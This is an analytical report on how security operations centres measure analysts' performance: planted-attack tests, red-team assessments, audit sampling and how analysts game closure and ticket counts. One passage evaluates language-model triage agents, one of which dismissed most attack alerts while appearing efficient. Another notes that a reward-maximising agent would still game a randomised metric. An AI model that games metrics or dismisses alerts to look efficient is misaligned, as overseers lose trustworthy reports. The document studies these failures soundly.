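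The researchers randomly assigned 32 groups the sensor's default rules. The other 31 groups had the same rules minus 2,753 (14%) that flag activity of no concern to this university, such as the use of chat programs and the Tor anonymity network. Neither attack triggered any of the removed rules, so all the groups received the same alerts about the attacks, but the groups with fewer rules received fewer irrelevant alerts.

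| | Default rules (32 groups) | Fewer rules (31 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the Mirai attack | 10 | 12 |
| Reported the Exim attack | 9 | 17 |
| Reported both | 1 | 7 |
| Reported neither | 14 | 9 |
| Reports about something else | 54 | 60 |

Removing the irrelevant rules roughly doubled the share of groups that found the Exim attack, from 28% to 55% (*p* = 0.03), but made no significant difference to the share that found the Mirai attack. This is decent evidence for Chismon's limit on false positives, and it shows that planted attacks can reveal the effect of a fairly minor change. A count of closed alerts could easily have made the default rules look better, since the groups using them had more alerts to close.

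The results also show how hard it is to design a fair test. The researchers considered the Exim attack more advanced because it raised fewer alerts, yet 26 groups found it and only 22 found Mirai. They counted an attack as found if the group named the right attacker and victim, which doesn't require much understanding. Only five of the 26 groups that reported the Exim attack recognised the scan that came before the break-in. Each attacker did two things afterwards, and no group correctly identified both for either attack.

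The researchers acknowledge that students are not professional analysts. They also measured accuracy but not how quickly the groups detected the attacks, although the method allows for it.

### Two SOCs under the same attack

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two red-team assessments it had run at the same time. *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (IntelFusions, 2026) describes how the testers got into a government services body through a web application that still had its default passwords. This let them send phishing emails from an internal address and gain access to four workstations. They used badly configured security certificates to impersonate privileged users and took over the whole Windows domain, the system that controls the organisation's accounts and machines. Nobody responded, and the testers even read the security team's email to see whether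 anyone had noticed them. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one of the organisations didn't know about the breach until CISA told it.

ComplianceHub, a website about security compliance, quotes CISA's finding that the government body's SOC received medium- and low-severity alerts about the attack, but that "thousands of false positive alerts", many of higher severity, obscured them. ComplianceHub adds that an auditor would have found a documented monitoring process, ticket records and evidence that staff reviewed alerts, and would have passed the SOC. This is a strong example for Chismon's argument, because the records of activity looked fine and it took a simulated attack to show that the SOC was missing attacks.

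The other organisation, a water utility, did much better at first. Its staff caught the first malicious file and isolated the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, all faster than CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. According to GRC Report, this forced CISA to switch to an "assumed breach" exercise, in which the testers start inside the network. The SOC then caught some of the testers' activity, but not enough to stop them taking over the entire domain there too.

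*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) treats the utility's result as a success. That is fair for the phishing attack, which the utility's SOC stopped. But a real attacker who got in another way could have taken control of everything, as the testers did. Anyone applying Chismon's test must therefore still decide which stage of an attack counts and what "timely" means.

It is also unclear why the two SOCs did so differently. *The perfect SOC* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, who thinks the gap "had nothing to do with tools or maturity" and that the utility had a better idea of what normal activity looked like. This fits the SAIBERSOC result, where less clutter helped, but two organisations are too few to rule out other explanations.

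### Objections to testing people with simulated attacks

A SOC that misses a basic attack clearly has a problem, but one that catches a single attack may have been lucky. Even a SOC that catches only half of all attacks will catch three in a row one time in eight. Chismon therefore goes too far in telling worried managers, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that hiring reputable testers will settle whether their SOC has a problem. For testers to be 95% confident that a SOC catches at least nine attacks in ten, it would have to catch 29 attacks without a miss, far more than most organisations could afford to commission from a red team.

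Automatic planting makes such numbers more realistic, though it tests less. SAIBERSOC's experiment used only network traffic, so the supposed victim machine never received the attack. An analyst who examined that machine would find nothing wrong and might sensibly close the alert. SAIBERSOC says the tool could also plant entries in the machines' own logs, which would help. Even so, planted traffic doesn't show whether the SOC can contain a real intruder. It would be sensible to plant attacks often and occasionally use a red team to test the response as well.

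A SOC can also get worse between exercises. For months before its breach, Capita was answering only about a quarter of its urgent alerts on time, and a customer who saw only the result of an annual test might not have known. Chismon would reply that the manager can follow those figures internally, but Capita's managers already knew about the problem, and that was not enough to get it fixed. Keeping the figures private makes them harder to game, but it also prevents anyone outside from pressing the company to act.

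Staff may also realise they are being tested. The researchers told the SAIBERSOC students to expect at least one attack and offered them half an exam bonus point for identifying an attacker. Analysts in a real SOC may go months without seeing a successful attack and have no such reason to stay alert. The students' detection rates therefore probably overstate what the same people would achieve on a normal shift, although 23 of the 63 groups still found neither attack. But analysts who see as much test traffic as NCSA's did may start to assume that anything suspicious is another test.

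The usual reply is to test without warning. In early 2023, CISA ran a SILENTSHIELD assessment at a US federal agency. In these assessments, testers imitate a foreign government's hackers over a long period without notice and measure how long they could stay in the network. They work with the defenders only afterwards. Someone at the organisation normally has to authorise such a test, so its secrecy still depends on a few people keeping quiet. Secrecy about each test matters less when planted attacks are frequent. If analysts know that any alert could be a test but cannot tell which, they have to treat them all properly. However, they also spend time investigating attacks that never happened.

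A SOC could also prepare for the test, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies to Chismon's own measure. They mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. If exercise results are the only figures a SOC reports, its managers have a reason to schedule their best analysts for the week of the exercise, or to choose lenient testers. In its post, Secure.com warns of a less deliberate version, in which a team tunes its rules to the exact steps of past tests and then misses an attacker who does something slightly different.

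Outside testers, secret dates and varied attacks all make it harder to prepare for a test. Some preparation is useful, because a SOC that practises catching phishing and stolen certificates should get better at catching real attackers who use them. Practising closing tickets quickly has no such benefit. Preparation is wasted mainly when a rule matches the testers' tool and not the technique behind it. At the government body, CISA's team used BloodHound, a common program for mapping a Windows network, which it had modified so that the security software would not recognise it.

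## The case for keeping the numbers but balancing and auditing them

Companies that drop ticket and time figures altogether can lose a useful warning sign. Capita's response times showed for months that its SOC could not keep up. Many practitioners would keep the figures as long as people read them together and someone checks a share of the closed work. Bajko (2017), in *Mistakes to avoid when measuring SOC performance*, a post for the managed security provider Expel, argues that companies mostly measure the right things, but in the wrong way or for the wrong reasons. This view is milder than the one Help Net Security attributes to the NCSC's Chismon.

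Muller (2025), in *A New Way to Think About Metrics in Security Operations*, separates metrics to watch from metrics to improve. He would watch the number of incidents and the share of alerts that Tier 1 escalates without setting targets for them, because both depend on what attackers do. He would try to improve the false positive rate and the share of tasks that software handles. The automation target is risky at triage, where a SOC can raise the figure by letting software close alerts that nobody reads. Muller does specify tasks that a SOC can automate securely, but the percentage doesn't show whether the SOC has automated them securely.

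### Reading figures in pairs

*An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)*, from the research firm Forrester, calls a single metric useless and gives the example of detection accuracy and mean time to detect. A SOC with fast but inaccurate detection could wait for more evidence before raising an alert, while one with slow but accurate detection could raise alerts on less evidence. A manager would need both figures to know which change to make. Forrester reports no test of this advice.

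A small case study shows why one figure can mislead. Gwavava and Morin, in *Mismatched SOCs*, ranked the eleven junior analysts of a student-run SOC on four measures. One analyst closed tickets fastest but came eighth for the number of tickets and ninth for handling severe ones. Another came first on both of those measures but eighth for speed. A manager who looked only at speed would have preferred the first analyst, who may have picked the easy tickets.

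Pairing metrics also helps with AI triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five standard ways of running a language-model agent on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. One method investigated each alert three times and took a majority vote. It passed only 8.5% of alerts to people, the fewest of the five, but dismissed 54% of the attack alerts. Since 18% of the alerts came from attacks, any method that passes on only 8.5% must miss more than half of them. The paper's own system passed on 18.4% of alerts and missed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

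The choice of which metrics to pair matters, because people can game some pairs together. CyberCX's *Measurements that matter* pairs the number of incidents an analyst closes per day with the accuracy of the analyst's verdicts. But attacks are so rare that an analyst who closes everything unread does well on both, as does one who picks easy alerts.

The share of attack alerts missed is a better metric to pair with speed. An analyst could reduce it to zero by escalating every alert, so the escalation rate has to be tracked too. Improving both at once takes better judgement or an easier set of alerts. To rule out easier alerts, a SOC can assign alerts automatically and compare analysts only on similar ones. A developer could likewise cap missed attacks when training an agent. All of this depends on knowing which alerts were attacks, so some kind of audit is still needed.

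### Objectives borrowed from software reliability

Google's security teams use a method from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. *Achieving Autonomic Security Operations* (Nguyen and Chuvakin, 2022) explains its terms. A service-level indicator is something the team measures, such as the time to triage an alert. A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator, and a service-level agreement (SLA) adds consequences for missing it.

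The team also sets an error budget, which is how often it may miss an objective. Suppose a SOC aims to triage 95% of its 200 urgent alerts a week within an hour. Its budget is then ten late alerts a week, so an analyst can take three hours over a suspicious case if needed. Nguyen and Chuvakin point out that most defenders would rather catch the attacker than meet the objective.

They also advise against basing a target on current performance. If an analyst handles 30 alerts a day, a manager might ask for 35. But if 5,000 arrive, the SOC still ignores 4,965 and needs better rules, more automation or more staff. Google instead bases its target on what the defence requires, and aims to confirm a detection within an hour of the event, ideally within five minutes.

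Nguyen and Chuvakin prefer percentiles to averages. An average response of 20 minutes could mean that every alert took about 20 minutes, or that almost all took five minutes and one took six hours. They think the late one was probably the most dangerous. Google therefore tracks the median triage time and the 95th percentile, the time within which analysts triage 95% of alerts. But even the 95th percentile can hide the slow alert in their example. If 23 alerts take five minutes and one takes six hours, the average is about 20 minutes and the 95th percentile is five minutes, so a SOC also has to look at its slowest alerts individually.

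Google's teams also review every escalated alert to check whether the analysis went deep enough and whether the analyst seems tired of that type of alert. This review doesn't cover alerts that analysts wrongly closed without escalating. Nguyen and Chuvakin describe their company's practice but give no results showing that it catches more attacks.

There is little agreement on which metrics a SOC should choose. Vahteri's master's thesis, *Framework for SOC performance metrics and enhancement* (2025), found earlier proposals partly inadequate and settled on five metrics for comparing SOCs. Nguyen and Chuvakin have not seen a team succeed with more than ten metrics.

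### Inspecting closed alerts like factory goods

Expel checks a sample of everything its analysts handle, including the alerts they close. Peters and Hencinski (2021) explain that the company took its method from ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting goods in batches, now in its third edition as ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). It works like this:

1. Expel divides each day's work into three batches of roughly 500 alerts, 30 investigations and two or three incidents.
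2. The size of each batch determines how many items to inspect. Expel uses the lightest of the standard's three general levels and inspects 20 alerts, five investigations and up to three incidents.
3. A program draws the sample at random from the day and night shifts.
4. A reviewer goes through each item with a check sheet, which asks, for example, whether the analyst took the right action.
5. The reviewer corrects and records any defects. If there are more than four in a batch, the day's work fails.

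The two stricter levels would require sampling 50 or 80 alerts from a batch of 500, according to QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023). Through its inspections, Expel found that its analysts investigated alerts from Amazon's cloud service inconsistently and made many mistakes in typed reports, so it automated parts of both jobs. Peters and Hencinski give no figures on missed attacks.

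The pass mark is lenient. If one alert in ten is defective, and each defective alert counts as one defect, the alerts pass 96% of the time. If one in five is defective, they still pass 63% of the time. The running record of defects is therefore more useful than the daily result.

Wrong closures should be much rarer than that. If a share *p* of closures is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

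*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, a sample of 100 has only a 9.5% chance of containing a wrong closure. For a 95% chance, reviewers have to examine about 3,000 closed alerts, which takes 150 days at Expel's rate of 20 a day. A clean sample of 100 is not very reassuring, because a SOC that wrongly closed 3% of its alerts would still produce one about 5% of the time. Manufacturers have the same trouble with very rare defects, and ISO has a separate standard for rates counted per million items, *Acceptance sampling procedures by attributes* (2017), which covers how to combine evidence from several samples.

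Sampling is much better at finding careless work. If analysts skip a required step in a fifth of their cases, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them 99% of the time. Expel's check sheet mainly covers this kind of lapse, and catching it matters if skipped steps lead to wrong closures.

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues observed five junior analysts at a commercial SOC during 400 investigations, with planted attacks among the real alerts. The analysts often relied on assumptions and did not consider all the relevant evidence. There is some evidence that a set order of checks helps. In an earlier study by Kersten and other researchers, following one raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%, so an analyst who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 73% of the time. A reviewer can check whether an analyst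 followed the steps without knowing whether the alert was an attack, though analysts may start ticking off the steps without thinking.

### Looking where mistakes are likely

Reviewers can find more wrong closures by concentrating on the riskiest alerts. Suppose analysts close 100,000 alerts, 100 of them wrongly, and the manager can identify in advance a group of 10,000 alerts that contains 80 of those mistakes. The error rate in that group is 0.8%, eight times the overall rate.

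| Closures reviewed | Chance of finding a mistake, random sample | Chance of finding a mistake, riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 15% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 500 | 39% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Almost certain |

A 95% chance now takes about 370 reviews. Such a group is hard to identify. In the test of AI triage methods, wrong dismissals were more common when the agent's searches found nothing. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Across the five methods, 18% of dismissals after empty searches were wrong, against about 9% of the others. Reviewing those dismissals first would roughly double the mistakes found per alert reviewed, a useful gain but far smaller than the eightfold gain in the invented example. The other 65% of wrong dismissals fall outside that group. Human analysts may make mistakes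 on different kinds of alerts.

The manager should still draw part of the sample at random, because auditing only the suspect group would miss mistakes elsewhere, and analysts who learn the criteria could keep their closures out of that group. The manager also has to weight the results by the size of each group, since a SOC that gets 0.8% of its riskiest closures wrong has a much lower error rate overall.

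### Reviewers with the same blind spots

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents for incident response, states that Tier 2 analysts typically catch 85–90% of real attacks. If reviewers catch 85% of mistakes, the number of reviews needed rises from 3,000 to about 3,500. The real number is probably higher, because a reviewer with the same training and logs as the first analyst is likely to make the same mistake.

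The AI triage test shows how much mistakes can overlap. All five methods missed the same 26 attack alerts. Given their individual miss rates, we would expect all five to miss only about nine of the same alerts if their mistakes were unrelated. The methods all ran on the same language model, which makes them a fair comparison for colleagues who learned the job together.

Letting an agent review its own reasoning introduced more errors than it fixed. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 and changed 132. The researchers' own system instead gives the proposed verdict and the evidence to a separate agent, which challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. Another agent then acts as judge, and it corrected 31 wrong proposals and overturned no right ones. A SOC could do something similar by hiding the first analyst's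 verdict from the reviewer. The phishing experiment at Microsoft also supports this, since analysts who saw a false verdict missed far more malicious emails.

Software could also remove the need for sampling. A Cloud Security Alliance article recommends scoring work against a written rubric and using AI to check all of it. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes a language-model system that criticises analysts' reports. In one example, it objects that an analyst gave too little technical evidence for dismissing an alert as traffic for "business purposes". Only a few SOC practitioners took part in the evaluation, and the researchers say they still need to test whether the system improves reports in practice. An AI reviewer that checks everything can still consistently miss the same kinds of attack, especially if the same model did the triage.

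### Scoring analysts on quality as well as quantity

Agyepong, Cherdantseva and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic method for measuring the performance*, tried to combine both in one score. They object to plain counts because these reward analysts for picking easy incidents. They also leave out time measures, which analysts consider misleading when someone else causes the delay.

Eight SOC experts compared the parts of an analyst's job in pairs, rating how much more important one was than the other. The researchers turned these ratings into weights, totalling 100, for 31 measures. The quality of the analysis received the largest weight, 10.8, and that of the incident report received 6.4. Analysing a critical alert received 2.7, and analysing a low-priority one received 1.0.

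To judge quality, the manager reads one randomly chosen report per analyst and gives it up to seven points for details such as who attacked, what they did, when, and what the organisation should do next. The manager may use the same mark for the quality of the analysis. The method then multiplies each mark or count by its weight and adds the results.

Quality has less influence than the weights suggest, because the quality mark stops at seven and the counts have no limit. Raising the quality mark from lowest to highest adds about 65 points. An analyst can gain as much by handling 64 more low-priority alerts, which takes just over two hours at two minutes each. The researchers collected scores monthly, so an analyst could easily make up for poor analysis with volume. Capping the counts or requiring a minimum quality mark would help.

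Two SOCs tried the method for four months, and 17 people answered a survey afterwards. They found it useful and easy to use, though some found it time-consuming, and 92% of the analysts said the guidelines had improved their reports. The trial had no comparison group and did not measure whether the analysts missed fewer attacks, so it mainly shows that they were willing to use the method.

Combining several figures doesn't guarantee balance either. Gwavava and Morin added up each analyst's ranks on the four measures and compared the totals with the SOC manager's ratings for qualities such as technical skill, curiosity and teamwork. The two analysts with the worst totals came second and fourth in the manager's ratings, and across all eleven analysts the two rankings were practically unrelated. The four measures covered speed and the number and severity of tickets, but not whether the verdicts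 were right. However, the manager's ratings didn't measure attacks caught, so the study can't show which ranking was better.

### Choosing the measure at random

CyberCX, whose SOC in New South Wales has about 30 analysts, suggests pooling measures with opposite incentives and picking some at random each week or month, so that people don't concentrate on one figure. The pairs include speed versus accuracy, handling many similar incidents versus handling a variety, and writing detection rules versus hunting for threats. Analysts would know how the system works but not which measures would be picked next.

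*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's economic model to a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and an employer who does not. If the worker knows how much each task pays, they concentrate too much on the easier one. The employer can instead choose at random between two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, and keep the choice secret until the work is done.

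Suppose a manager will toss a coin at the end of the month to decide whether a bonus of up to £100 rewards closures or careful investigation. An analyst who only closes alerts receives £100 or nothing, while one who divides the time equally receives £50 either way. The average is the same, but someone who dislikes risk will divide the time. Ederer and colleagues show that an open scheme, in which workers know in advance how each task will be rewarded, is better if workers are not risk-averse enough or if the employer gains too little from a balance between the tasks. Workers also want higher pay to accept the uncertainty. An RL agent that maximises its average reward is risk-neutral, so the coin toss alone would not make it divide its time.

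CyberCX gives no results from its approach, and the theory assumes that the employer can measure both tasks to some extent. Picking accuracy at random one week in four doesn't make it easier to find out which closures were wrong.

### Attacks that no sample can contain

Yang and colleagues found that four attacks at NCSA raised no relevant network alerts, so a reviewer could have re-examined every alert and learned nothing about them. Sampling is still a reasonable way to check analysts' decisions, with threat hunting used to find attacks that raise no alerts, provided nobody presents a good audit result as proof that the SOC catches attacks.

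Planted attacks can help a SOC estimate how often its analysts dismiss real ones. Ten attacks that Kersten and colleagues planted at a working SOC produced 22 attack alerts. If a SOC planted enough attacks to produce 50 separate alerts and its analysts wrongly closed ten of them, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a plausible range of about 10% to 34%. This estimate is rough, but reviewing 3,000 ordinary closures might turn up only three mistakes and would not show how many attacks the analysts had caught. If a planted attack raises no alert, the SOC has found a gap in its detection rules.

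## How analysts game closures and ticket counts

The NCSC's advice to keep ticket figures away from analysts and the practice of auditing closed alerts are both based on the assumption that people work differently when managers count their closures. The assumption is reasonable, but good evidence is hard to collect because analysts have little reason to admit that they close alerts unread, and SOCs rarely let outsiders watch analysts work. The main sources are one long piece of fieldwork, several sets of interviews, a small case study at a university, and stories from people who have worked with SOCs, mostly published by security vendors.

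### Fieldwork in five SOCs

In *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (2017), Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues got around the problem by having five students take jobs in SOCs. After years of interviews and short visits, they had an anthropologist train the students, who had computer science backgrounds, in participant observation, where researchers join in the work of the people they study. The fieldwork covered two academic and three corporate SOCs over four years.

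The researchers found that a SOC's aim of protecting the organisation often conflicts with its aim of convincing senior managers that it is worth its budget. They call the first the right thing and the second the required thing. To produce figures for senior managers, a SOC may ask its analysts to close a certain number of tickets a day and to work only on projects that management considers important. SOC managers tend to concentrate on these figures because they immediately affect the budget.

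The paper opens with Adam, an analyst whose story combines several people's experiences. Adam closes the easy events and adds each one to his score for the day. He escalates anything hard to the upper tier, because the number of events he closes is his "trophy book" and he sees no point in spending long on any of them. He also sends an infected machine to be wiped because the written procedure requires it, and feels guilty that he can't pursue a better solution.

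The count is only one of Adam's reasons for escalating. When he started the job, he tried to investigate properly but repeatedly lacked access to the systems he needed. Later in his shift, he spots an interesting alert and starts work on it without thinking about his score. His first search times out and the second finds nothing. If his manager stopped counting closures, Adam would still have to escalate many of the hard alerts.

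This is good evidence that analysts escalate work to protect their closure count, since trained observers did the job themselves for long periods. But a composite can't show how common the behaviour is, and the paper gives no numbers. Escalation is probably the least dangerous way to game a closure count. The alert goes to someone with more experience and better access, so the main risk is that the upper tier gets too many alerts to examine properly.

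### Closing without investigating

*Escaping Dante's SOC Inferno* (Skrei, 2020) gives the clearest account of deliberate gaming. Skrei, who worked on technology for eBay's SOC before joining the security vendor Exabeam, once discovered an analyst who had improved her figures by repeatedly closing the same incident. Its alerts fired when a company executive used a badge to enter the building. The analyst wasn't dismissing attacks, so the direct harm was the time she could have spent on other alerts.

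Skrei also says that some analysts close incidents without really investigating them, to reduce their average time to resolution. He says others wipe a compromised machine and return it to service without finding out what went wrong or whether other machines are exposed to the same threat. These practices are more dangerous, but he gives no specific case of either and doesn't say how common they are.

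Rapid7's *Metrics That Matter and Curtailing the Cobra Effect*, a post by another security vendor, shows how much bulk closure can lower average closing times. Suppose a team receives 100 alerts, closes 75 immediately using a rule of thumb, and spends 15 minutes on each of the other 25. The median time to close is zero and the mean is 3 minutes 45 seconds. Rapid7 recommends also reporting the upper quartile, which it gives as 15 minutes, because this is much harder to reduce without real improvement. But in this example the upper quartile falls exactly on the boundary between the two groups, so bulk-closing one more alert would reduce it to zero.

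The evidence that analysts investigate too little is stronger than the evidence about why they do. Kersten and colleagues saw junior analysts overlook relevant evidence. Another field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), tested 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC on six cases based on real alarms from their own network. The analysts had to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and explain why in their own words. They decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause.

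A manager who checked only the verdicts at that SOC would have seen mostly good work. The result also makes gaming harder to identify, because these analysts often misunderstood the alert even in a research exercise that did not test a closure target. A shallow investigation on an ordinary shift therefore doesn't prove that the analyst was trying to meet a target.

### Easy tickets and empty updates

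Choosing easy tickets is the most obvious way to raise a closure count, but there is surprisingly little evidence that analysts do it. Splunk's *Busywork Is Breaking the SOC* argues that rewarding analysts for closing or merely interacting with many tickets encourages them to favour the easy ones, though this is a vendor's opinion, offered without an example.

If managers count the tickets an analyst has worked on, the analyst can raise the count without closing any. Bajko recalls that early in his career, his SOC measured everything its managers could think of, including the number of tickets worked. When a ticket about a device outage had gone a week without an update, staff were supposed to find out what was wrong. Because of that measure, they instead wrote "Device still not connected" and moved on.

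Bajko doesn't say what the devices were. If any of them sent logs to the SOC, the team would have kept missing whatever those logs might have revealed, while the ticket history showed regular attention. He also warns that when critical alerts impress managers most, analysts start to label minor ones as critical, which can distract the team from real problems.

His account covers only one workplace, and the company that published it sells SOC services. It is still more useful than a general warning about bad incentives, because he describes a specific behaviour first-hand and gives the measure as the reason for it.

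### Many poor detection rules

The NCSC warns that counting detection rules encourages people to write many poor ones. A Rapid7 post describes something similar at a SOC that its author considers one of the more effective they have worked with. Managers judged a team of data scientists by how many new detections they produced, and the analysts by how many alerts they triaged. The analysts also had to meet a demanding SLA and approve each new detection before it went live.

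The analysts tended to approve detections whose alerts they could quickly mark as false positives and to reject those that took longer to investigate, even when more of the alerts were real. This produced a huge number of easily dismissed false positives, which helped both teams meet their targets. The author doesn't accuse anyone of acting in bad faith.

This incentive can be strong enough to make analysts reject a more efficient detection rule, as in this invented example. Rule A produces 200 alerts a week, which take a minute each to dismiss, and one of them comes from an attack. Rule B produces 20 alerts a week, which take 20 minutes each, and four come from attacks. Analysts judged on closures would reject Rule B, because they can close only three of its alerts in an hour, compared with 60 of Rule A's. But the SOC spends 100 minutes of work per attack alert under Rule B and 200 minutes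 under Rule A.

Rapid7 suggests judging each detection by how many true positives it yields for the money spent reviewing its alerts. This would favour Rule B, provided analysts classified its alerts correctly. If they dismissed the attacks to save time, Rule B would score badly and the SOC might remove it. The calculation also assumes that missed attacks cost nothing, an assumption the author admits is absurd and makes only to keep the example simple.

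Rejecting good rules is probably the hardest of these behaviours to catch with an audit, because auditors have no alert to review when only a rejected rule would have detected an attack.

### The Tulsa case study

Gwavava and Morin, from the University of Tulsa, compared student analysts' figures with what their managers wanted from them. The eleven students worked part-time at Tier 1, alongside two full-time Tier 2 analysts, one of whom managed the SOC.

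The researchers took four performance indicators from earlier studies: average time from opening a ticket to closing it, number of tickets closed, ticket severity, and average time spent on false positives. They ranked the students on each indicator and added up the ranks. They also interviewed the SOC manager and the university's chief information security officer for about an hour each, and drew nine goals from their answers: work ethic, learning, problem solving, technical proficiency, curiosity, collaboration, communication, accountability and openness to feedback. The SOC manager then scored every student from −2 to 2 on each goal.

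The table shows each student's rank, with 1 as the best. The order of all eleven students is the same on both time indicators, so those indicators share a column.

| Analyst | Speed (both time indicators) | Tickets closed | Severity | All four indicators | Nine goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 11 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| J | 10 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
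| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 5 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| I | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| K | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| F | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 (tied) | 9 |
| E | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| G | 2 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 11 |

Analyst B closed the fewest tickets and ranked tenth on the indicators, but ranked second on the goals, with a positive score for all nine goals. Analyst F tied for second on the indicators but ranked ninth on the goals, with negative scores for work ethic and technical proficiency. Analyst H ranked first on both the indicators and the goals.

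A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a student's two overall ranks and *n* is the number of students, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The squared differences add up to 247, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 1,482/1,320, or about −0.12. Averaging the tied ranks changes it to −0.07. Students who did well on the indicators were no more likely to do well on the goals. But with only eleven people the estimate is imprecise, and the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5.

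The total also counts speed twice, because the two time indicators produced the same ranking. Speed has a correlation of about −0.5 with the goals, meaning that faster students tended to get lower scores from the manager. The number and severity of tickets correlate weakly and positively with the goals, at about 0.2 and 0.3. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but they suggest that speed may be the worst indicator for judging an analyst.

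Gwavava and Morin conclude that analysts at this SOC appear to have an incentive to neglect its goals in pursuit of better figures. They may be right, but they didn't measure anyone's intentions. They calculated the indicators themselves from the SOC's software and left how analysts perceive such indicators to future research. The students may not have been trying to improve these figures.

The closest thing to gaming in the data is analyst K, whose speed the researchers think may come from picking easy tickets. Analyst G was also fast and closed few tickets. But the ticket counts were raw totals, so a part-time student who worked fewer shifts would also have closed fewer tickets. A student who happened to get simple tickets would have been fast without choosing them.

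The goals are also a limited standard. They depend on one manager's opinion, and the manager gave analysts F and K identical scores on all nine, which suggests a general impression more than nine separate judgements. Above all, nobody measured how many attacks each student missed, so we can't tell whether Analyst B was the most careful of them or the least useful.

### Overload and boredom

Analysts also cut corners because they have too much to do. Bridges, Iannacone and colleagues interviewed 13 security staff from five organisations for *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018). One said analysts in their organisation get only ten minutes to triage an alert because there are so many. An analyst there who stops after ten minutes is following instructions, and would probably miss the same attacks even if nobody counted closures.

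Boredom has similar effects. The first fieldworker in the study by Sundaramurthy and colleagues had to search 70 gigabytes of logs a day to handle malware alerts. Each alert took about ten minutes, and there were at least 15 a day. Within weeks the fieldworker was frustrated and burned out. *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, an earlier paper by Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues from the same project, draws on six months in a corporate SOC and describes poor judgement about security events as one result of burnout.

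The researchers then built a tool that gathered the same information in ten seconds, cutting the time for fifteen events from two and a half hours to two and a half minutes. The analysts still handled the malware alerts on time and had more time for difficult work. The tool eased the conflict between doing the right thing and doing what the manager required, even though the requirements stayed the same, so at least part of the problem was workload.

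When the manager saw how easy the tool was, they told a compliance analyst to handle malware alerts as well. The analyst had no experience of this work and found the tool too technical, so the researchers had to redesign the interface.

A survey by the vendor CriticalStart suggests that this kind of pressure changes how analysts see their job. According to the news site OODA Loop, only 41% of the SOC staff surveyed still considered analysing and remediating threats their main task, down from 70% a year earlier. A quarter said it was to reduce the time it takes to investigate an alert, and 18% said it was to investigate as many alerts as possible. This appears to be the survey of 50 analysts covered in Barracuda's *Security analyst burnout should be top of mind on Labor Day* (2019), in which case a quarter is only 12 or 13 people. Some analysts had adopted speed as a goal, though possibly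 to reach more of the queue.

To separate gaming from overload, a SOC could remove a closure target while keeping the workload the same. If analysts then investigated more thoroughly, the target was partly responsible. None of these studies tried this. The two causes probably reinforce each other, since an overloaded analyst has to neglect some alerts and a closure target encourages neglecting the ones that take longest.

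### How good the evidence is

Interviews provide little direct evidence of gaming, but they show that many people in SOCs distrust the figures. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers. The analysts considered counts ineffective and thought managers used them to show false improvement. One complained that the number of events includes false positives and makes a SOC appear to improve. For *Towards a Framework for Measuring the Performance of a Security Operations Center* (2020), Agyepong, Cherdantseva and colleagues interviewed 12 people, and more than 90% wanted managers to judge analysts on the quality of their analysis and reports. Some of Bridges and colleagues' interviewees said that simple metrics don't measure what matters, and one noted that a better tool can make the figures worse because it may leave only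 the alerts that take more time.

The evidence for each behaviour looks different depending on whether the question is if it happens or if a target causes it.

| Behaviour | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that a target causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing with little investigation | Good: Kersten and colleagues observed shallow investigations at a working SOC | Weak: testimony from Skrei |
| Escalating whatever is hard | Fairly good: fieldwork by Sundaramurthy and colleagues | Moderate: the closure count mattered, but so did lack of access |
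| Choosing easy tickets | Weak: a guess about one student by Gwavava and Morin | Weak: opinion from Splunk and others |
| Updating tickets without progress | Limited: one first-hand account from Bajko | Limited: the same account |
| Favouring poor detection rules | Limited: one account from Rapid7 | Limited: the same account |

This evidence is enough to believe that some analysts game closures and ticket counts. The accounts come from different workplaces and match what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. We don't know how many analysts do it, and vendors have a reason to tell stories about badly run SOCs.

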